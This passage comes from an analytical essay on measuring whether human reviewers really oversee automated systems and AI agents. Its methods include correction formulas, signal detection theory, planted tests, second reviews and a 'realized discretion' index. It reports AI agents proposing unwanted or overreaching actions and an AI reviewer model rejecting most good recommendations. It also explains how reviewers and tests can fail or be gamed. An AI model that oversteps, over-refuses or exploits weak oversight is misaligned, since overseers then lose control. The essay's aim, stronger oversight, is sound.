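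The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the risk-scoring system VioGén had assessed. The system had rated 55 of the women as at negligible or low risk.

These deaths show that some low ratings were badly wrong, but they do not show that the ratings were worthless or that officers were generally foolish to follow them. In November 2024, about 85 percent of women with active cases had a rating that implied little risk, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). If the ratings contained no information, about 85 percent of the women killed should have had low ratings too, but only 56 percent did. This comparison is rough because the figures cover different years.

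The 95 percent figure does not measure how many ratings a well-informed officer would have changed, either. Some agreement is built in, because officers already influence the result through their answers on the form. AlgorithmWatch also reports criticism that few officers have enough training in gender violence. An officer without that training might study a case for an hour and still have no grounds for raising the rating, so more time or fewer cases would not fix that failure of oversight.

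Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide a more encouraging example. They take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since 2016 a computer model has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. For a time, a glitch fed the model some incorrect data, so some scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

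A total override rate could have hidden this. Suppose two offices each receive 100 scores, of which 20 are wrong. Staff in the first office override 20 percent of the scores regardless of whether they are right, for a total of 20 overrides. Staff in the second override 15 percent of the correct scores and 40 percent of the wrong ones, which is 12 plus 8, also 20. Only in the second office is an overridden score more likely to be wrong than the average score.

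The Allegheny staff had advantages that users of AI agents often lack. They heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had independent grounds for disagreeing with the model. Screening calls was also their main job rather than an interruption to other work. Someone who relies on an agent's summary of its own work is much less able to notice an error.

### How the law treats constant agreement

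Courts and regulators have also had to decide whether a person who nearly always agrees with a computer is really making the decision. European data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. In one case that reached the EU's Court of Justice, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision.

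The Court disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might be unable to find out how the score was calculated, because the bank generally wouldn't know.

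This is close to the distinction between formal and real authority. The bank had the right to decide, but the Court asked what determined the outcome in practice. It didn't set a rate of agreement above which a decision counts as automated. That seems wise, since a bank that examined every application and independently concluded that people with poor scores were bad risks would also refuse nearly all of those people.

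Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explains that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and must weigh it up rather than apply it routinely. It also tells organizations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject the system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

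The regulator treats constant agreement as a reason to look for evidence that reviewers examined the decisions, without assuming that they didn't. These rules cover decisions about people, so they would rarely apply to a coding agent's commands but could easily apply to an AI agent that screens job applicants. A company using one would need to keep more than a list of approvals, such as a record of what its reviewers looked at and why they agreed.

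## Correcting override rates with planted tests and second reviews

A company that has to prove its reviewers really examine an AI agent's work needs to know how many unwanted actions the agent proposed and how many of those the reviewers stopped. A log of approvals contains neither number. The override rate depends on both, and epidemiologists have a formula for separating them, but it requires extra data, which the company can collect in several ways.

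### What share of the actions were unwanted?

Reviewers refuse some unwanted actions because they catch them, and some acceptable ones by mistake or for an unrelated reason. Let p be the share of unwanted actions among those the reviewers see, h the reviewers' detection rate and f their false-rejection rate. The override rate O is then

O = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 10 of 100 commands are unwanted, and a developer refuses 60 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. On average, the developer refuses 6 unwanted commands and 4.5 acceptable ones, so the override rate is 10.5 percent. That happens to be close to the true share of unwanted commands, even though the developer misses 4 of them and more than two in five refusals are mistakes.

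Rearranging the formula gives the share of unwanted actions:

p = (O − f) ÷ (h − f)

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a health survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3 percent) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test detected 94 percent of infections but also gave a positive result for 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for both kinds of error reduces the estimate to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. If none of them had tested positive, the estimate would have been 5.7 percent, and if two had, it would have been below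 zero.

Claude Code's figures have the same weakness, but worse. Its users refuse 3 percent of permission prompts, and Anthropic's hired testers caught 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands. The estimated share of unwanted commands depends heavily on the false-rejection rate, which Anthropic hasn't published. The table gives that share for three possible rates, and also shows what it would be if reviewers caught 90 percent of unwanted commands.

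| False-rejection rate | Unwanted share if reviewers catch 13.6% | Unwanted share if reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 3.3% |
| 2% | 8.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |

When reviewers catch only 13.6 percent of unwanted commands, each one they catch represents more than seven that the agent proposed. If the false-rejection rate is 2 percent, about 1.8 of every 3 refusals are mistakes, and the formula multiplies any error in that figure by the same factor. Raising the false-rejection rate by 0.1 percentage points lowers the estimate by about 0.8 points, compared with about 0.1 points when reviewers catch 90 percent of unwanted commands.

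Even with data on false rejections, an estimate of the share of unwanted commands can still be imprecise. Suppose a company checks 500 acceptable commands and finds that its users refused 10 of them, a false-rejection rate of 2 percent. The sampling error in that rate alone leaves the share of unwanted commands anywhere from zero to about 16 percent.

The formula does rule out some combinations of rates. If users refuse 3 percent of prompts, they can't have both a detection rate of 13.6 percent and a false-rejection rate of 4 percent, because the share of unwanted commands would then be negative. If the two rates are equal, the formula can't give that share, because reviewers would refuse the same share of actions however many were unwanted.

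None of the percentages in the table estimates how often Claude Code proposes something unwanted. The 3 percent comes from ordinary users working on their own projects, while the 13.6 percent comes from hired testers in a disposable environment and covers only clearly dangerous commands. Edwards and colleagues stress that the error rates must be transportable, meaning they also hold for the people whose results need correcting.

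Yan's experiment offers a check on this, because Yan knew which of the simulated assistant's actions were overreach. Participants who decided on every action themselves stopped about 60 percent of the overreach and 6 percent of the required actions. In another group, an AI model chose which ten actions each participant would decide on, and participants refused about 41 percent of them. Correcting that figure with the first group's error rates gives an estimate that 65 percent of these actions were overreach, which is fairly close to the true share of 70 percent.

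The correction would have done much worse for the participants who wrote their own rules, because they stopped only 33 percent of the overreach they saw. If they refused required actions as often as the people who approved everything themselves, their override rate was about 20 percent. The correction would then put overreach at 26 percent of their prompts, when the true share was 52 percent. A company could make the same mistake if it tested its reviewers, then introduced a new permission system and kept using the old error rates.

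### Telling good from bad and being ready to refuse

Someone who refused 13.6 percent of prompts at random would also catch 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones, so a detection rate means little without a false-rejection rate. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, uses both rates to measure separately how well a reviewer tells good actions from bad ones and how readily the reviewer refuses in general. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

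Imagine that every action makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Unwanted actions cause more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer refuses anything above a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold, and a lower c means that the reviewer refuses more readily. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas:

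d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who refuses at random has equal detection and false-rejection rates, so their d′ is 0.

These formulas change how we can interpret some of the earlier results. When Hossain and colleagues rearranged approval prompts to show an action's consequence, volunteers stopped 76 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 45 percent for prompts with a short description. They also refused 14 percent of harmless requests, up from 8 percent. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, so they got better at telling the requests apart. Their c fell from about 0.75 to 0.19, so they also became readier to refuse. If only their readiness had changed, they would have stopped about 57 percent of unsafe requests while refusing 14 percent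 of harmless ones. Readiness alone could therefore account for 12 of the 31 percentage points they gained in stopping unsafe requests.

Anthropic's testers may have been poor judges of which commands were dangerous, or they may have been reluctant to refuse. If they refused 2.8 percent of acceptable commands, their d′ was about 0.8. If they refused 0.1 percent, it was about 2, higher than that of the volunteers with the best prompts. In that case, the testers could tell dangerous commands from safe ones fairly well but almost never refused anything. Clearer prompts would help poor judges more than reluctant ones, who might need a reason to refuse.

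A rise in overrides can also come entirely from reviewers' suspicion. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five AI models reviewed an assistant's restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked them. The models caught at least 99 percent of the bad recommendations with or without this account. But as the account became more detailed, the model it affected most went from rejecting 58 percent of the good recommendations to 96 percent. Its override rate would have risen from about 79 to 98 percent while its detection of bad recommendations stayed almost perfect. People may react differently, since these reviewers were AI systems and the evidence against each bad recommendation was always on the screen.

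A low override rate can also reflect a sensible threshold. The best threshold depends on how rare unwanted actions are and what each kind of mistake costs. A reviewer should refuse when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an unwanted action as from an acceptable one, where

β = (acceptable actions ÷ unwanted actions) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a miss)

Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad as a false rejection. If 1 action in 100 is unwanted, β is about 2. If the agent improves until only 1 in 1,000 is unwanted, β rises to about 20, so the reviewer should approve many actions they should previously have rejected. Their detection rate would fall even though they were reviewing just as well as before.

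### Planted tests

Planted tests are the most direct way to measure a detection rate. Airports have used them for years in a system called threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real bags. American screeners who identify too few of these images in a month must take remedial training, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

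A company can plant tests among an AI agent's approval prompts, as long as approving a test does no harm, as in Anthropic's study. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests replaying real near misses and comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time. If they stop 15 percent of the bad actions under their normal workload and 80 percent with enough time, they have the skill but too much to review. If they stop 15 percent both times, a lighter workload won't help.

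Planted tests are practical for measuring a detection rate across many users, but judging one person takes a lot of prompts. Anthropic's 1,053 tests estimate the pooled detection rate to within about 2 points. If a single developer catches 10 of 20 tests, the true rate could be from about 27 to 73 percent, and at one test for every 50 prompts, those 20 tests would take 1,000 prompts. Perfect scores on a few tests also overstate people's detection rates. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction that adds half a catch and one test, so someone who catches all five tests has an estimated rate of 92 percent.

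Reviewers may also learn to spot the tests instead of the threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from a European airport. The screeners judged 34 percent to be visibly artificial or to show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65 percent of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those with the threat in a bag. Screeners at the airport caught 88 percent of the inserted threats, and they may well catch fewer real ones. Similarly, a command to wipe a hard drive would look very odd in a task to change a button's color. A more realistic test would fit its task, such as a database change that deletes one column too many.

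The people being tested can recognize the testers, too. American airports also run covert tests, in which people try to carry prohibited items through security. When the Transportation Security Administration had a contractor repeat its local staff's tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than before. Officials suspected that screeners had recognized some of the local testers, and staff at 7 of the 10 airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't know.

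Frequent tests can also change the behavior they measure. If 1 real action in 1,000 is unwanted and a company adds 1 test per 100 actions, its reviewers will see bad actions about eleven times as often. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that feedback changes how often people expect a rare target, which changes how ready they are to report one. A reviewer who learns after each test whether they passed may therefore become more careful, in which case the measured rate will overstate the share of bad actions they would catch without the tests. Anthropic largely avoided this problem by testing each person once.

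A company might want planted tests to make its reviewers more careful, which is partly why airports use them. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having each image screened twice.

### Reviewing a sample again

In a second review, someone examines a random sample of the actions that users approved, without knowing what the users decided. This review covers the mistakes an agent makes in actual use, including kinds that nobody thought to put in a planted test.

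Suppose users refuse 300 of 10,000 prompts. An expert examines all 300 refusals and 500 of the 9,700 approvals, mixed together so that the expert can't tell which is which. The expert agrees with 150 of the refusals and finds 10 unwanted actions among the approvals. Ten in 500 is 2 percent, which would be about 194 of the 9,700. The agent therefore proposed about 344 unwanted actions:

- unwanted share: 344 ÷ 10,000 = 3.4%
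- detection rate: 150 ÷ 344 = 44%
- false-rejection rate: 150 ÷ 9,656 = 1.6%

The company now has all the numbers for the correction formula without planting any tests. The numbers are rough because they depend on finding 10 unwanted actions in a sample of 500, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 62 percent.

Examining the refusals is especially worthwhile because there are so few to check. If half of the refusals are correct, users with an override rate of 3 percent stop unwanted actions in 1.5 percent of prompts. Dividing that 1.5 percent by the detection rate from planted tests gives the share of prompts that lead to unwanted actions, without needing a false-rejection rate. With the testers' detection rate of 13.6 percent, that share would be 11 percent.

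The main drawback is the expert time required. At five minutes each, the 800 reviews would take about 67 hours. The number of reviews needed rises quickly as the agent improves, because if only 1 approved action in 1,000 were unwanted, a sample of 500 would probably contain none.

An expert can also be wrong, and small errors matter when unwanted actions are rare. If the expert wrongly objects to 1 percent of acceptable actions, about 5 of the 10 they flagged were fine. If they also miss a fifth of the unwanted ones, the correction formula puts the share of unwanted actions among the approvals at about 1.3 percent instead of 2 percent. The formula can't correct for errors that the expert and the user both make. If both rely on the agent's summary, they may both miss what it leaves out, so the expert should look at the actual files and commands.

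The expert may also have different tastes from the user, and may dislike a shortcut that the user was happy with. The standard should be what an informed principal would have decided. The company could avoid this problem by asking users to review a few of their own approvals again, with more time and information. But people may defend their earlier decisions, so the company should mix in actions they haven't seen before.

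### Deciding before the agent does

When a developer would have been happy with any of several designs, planted tests and second reviews don't show whether the developer or the agent made the decision. The company can find out by asking the developer to choose before seeing the agent's proposal.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this idea to study people who receive advice from an AI system. The researchers looked at cases in which a person's first decision differed from the AI's advice, then counted how often the person switched to the advice when it was right and when it was wrong. People with good judgment should switch often when the advice is right and seldom when it is wrong, while people who defer to the AI will switch about equally often either way. Where nobody had recorded a first decision, the researchers estimated the switching from a separate group who decided without advice.

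A company could ask developers to choose among three designs for a password-reset page before they see which one an AI agent chose. Suppose developers who see the agent's design first accept it 97 percent of the time, but only 60 percent of those who choose first pick the same one. The agent's proposal then seems to have changed the outcome in up to 37 percent of cases. Some of these developers may have found the agent's reasons convincing, and others may not have cared which design they got, but in either case the agent influenced a choice that an override rate would count only as agreement.

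This method requires developers to do some of the thinking that the agent was supposed to do for them. It suits a few important choices with clear alternatives, but makes little sense for commands, since hardly anyone has a view on the next command before the agent proposes it. It can also fail if developers choose carelessly because they know the agent will give its answer next.

### How long reviewers take

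Review time is easy to collect, because most logs can record when a prompt appeared and when the user answered. A very short time can show that the user didn't read what they approved. Someone who approves a 200-line script in two seconds hasn't read it, unless they had seen it before. A long time is ambiguous, because the user may have been reading the script or doing something else.

Even when reviewers do read, more time doesn't always mean better decisions. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers answered slightly faster with a clearer arrangement of the facts than with a full log, and did no worse. Speeding up doesn't prove carelessness, since people get faster with practice, but it is a reason to look more closely. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that people searching for rare threats tend to answer faster and catch fewer of them. Review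 time is probably most useful for deciding which approvals to review again.

### An illustrative index

A detection rate covers only the actions that people see. Combining it with coverage gives a rough index of how much an agent settles for itself:

realized discretion = 1 − coverage × detection rate

This index is an illustration that nobody has validated. It is the probability that an unwanted action would go ahead, assuming that unwanted actions are as likely as others to reach a reviewer. It resembles the share of choices the principal doesn't examine, because in Aghion and Tirole's model a principal stops every unwanted proposal she examines and none of the others. If users see 40 percent of an agent's actions and would stop 13.6 percent of the unwanted ones among them, realized discretion is 1 − 0.4 × 0.136, or about 95 percent. Coverage should include only actions that the reviewer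 could have stopped. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

An average over all actions can be misleading, because people may approve trivial commands without checking them and examine dangerous ones closely. Weighting each action by its possible consequences corrects for this. In the following example, an agent takes 1,000 actions and users see about 40 percent of them.

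| Type of action | Number | Weight of each | Coverage | Detection rate | Realized discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits and commands | 900 | 1 | 35% | 10% | 96.5% |
| Changes to shared code | 90 | 10 | 80% | 30% | 76% |
| Changes to live systems | 10 | 100 | 100% | 80% | 20% |

The agent's realized discretion is 94 percent if every action counts equally and 63 percent with these weights. It would be 30 percent if each change to a live system had a weight of 1,000. The weights are a matter of judgment, so anyone who reports a weighted figure should also publish the weights and the figure for each type of action.

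Unlike an override rate, the index can distinguish careful users from careless ones even when the agent and its user agree. Suppose an agent never proposes anything unwanted and its users never refuse anything by mistake. The override rate is then zero both for a user who reads everything and would catch 90 percent of planted tests and for one who would catch 5 percent. With full coverage, the agent's realized discretion is 10 percent under the careful user and 95 percent under the careless one. The index still understates discretion when there are several acceptable options, since the careful user would have approved any of them.

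The index works less well when an agent anticipates its overseers' objections. If Weingast and Moran are right, an agency can follow its overseers' wishes closely because it fears punishment, even though they rarely examine its work. The index would put such an agency's discretion near 100 percent. The same could happen with an AI agent whose training has made it avoid whatever users tend to refuse. A high figure therefore shows only that reviewers would seldom stop an unwanted action, and the agent may rarely attempt one.

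The index also leaves out anything that happens after the review. Suppose users later undo 30 percent of the unwanted actions they missed. Realized discretion would then fall from 95 percent when the agent acts to about 66 percent after those corrections. You can't get the 30 percent from an ordinary reversal rate, because it doesn't show how many unwanted actions nobody found. The company could track the unwanted actions that a second review finds for a few months, without telling the users, and count how many the users undo. It could do this only with harmless faults, since it would have to fix anything serious at once.

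### If the override rate became a target

If a company tries to prevent rubber-stamping by requiring its reviewers to refuse a certain share of actions, the easiest way for them to comply is to refuse some at random. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for unwanted actions, and refuses only one of those 10 and nothing else. To meet a new target of 5 percent, the reviewer refuses another 49 prompts at random. The override rate rises from 0.1 to 5 percent, but on average the reviewer still misses more than eight of the ten unwanted actions, and the agent has to work around almost 50 pointless refusals. If its developer also trains it on those refusals, the agent may learn to avoid good actions.

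A target for a low override rate would be just as bad, because reviewers could meet it by approving everything. A company that sells an AI agent would have an interest in such a target.

The detection rate is harder to fake, but people can still game it. A reviewer who refuses everything catches every planted test, so the company also has to count false rejections. It could subtract the false-rejection rate from the detection rate in the index, which would give someone who refuses at random no credit. But reviewers could learn to recognize the tests or warn each other about them, and managers could choose easy ones. People who don't answer to those managers should therefore design the tests and change them often.

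Regulators face a similar choice. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum contrast simple checklists, which may not work, with experiments that take a lot of resources. A minimum override rate would take about as few resources as a checklist, but would probably have the same defect.

Test results can instead help a company decide how much work to give its reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking several signs of strain, including review times, override rates and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. When the load gets too high, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Reviewers have less reason to fake their results if poor results lead to fewer prompts to review rather than a reprimand.
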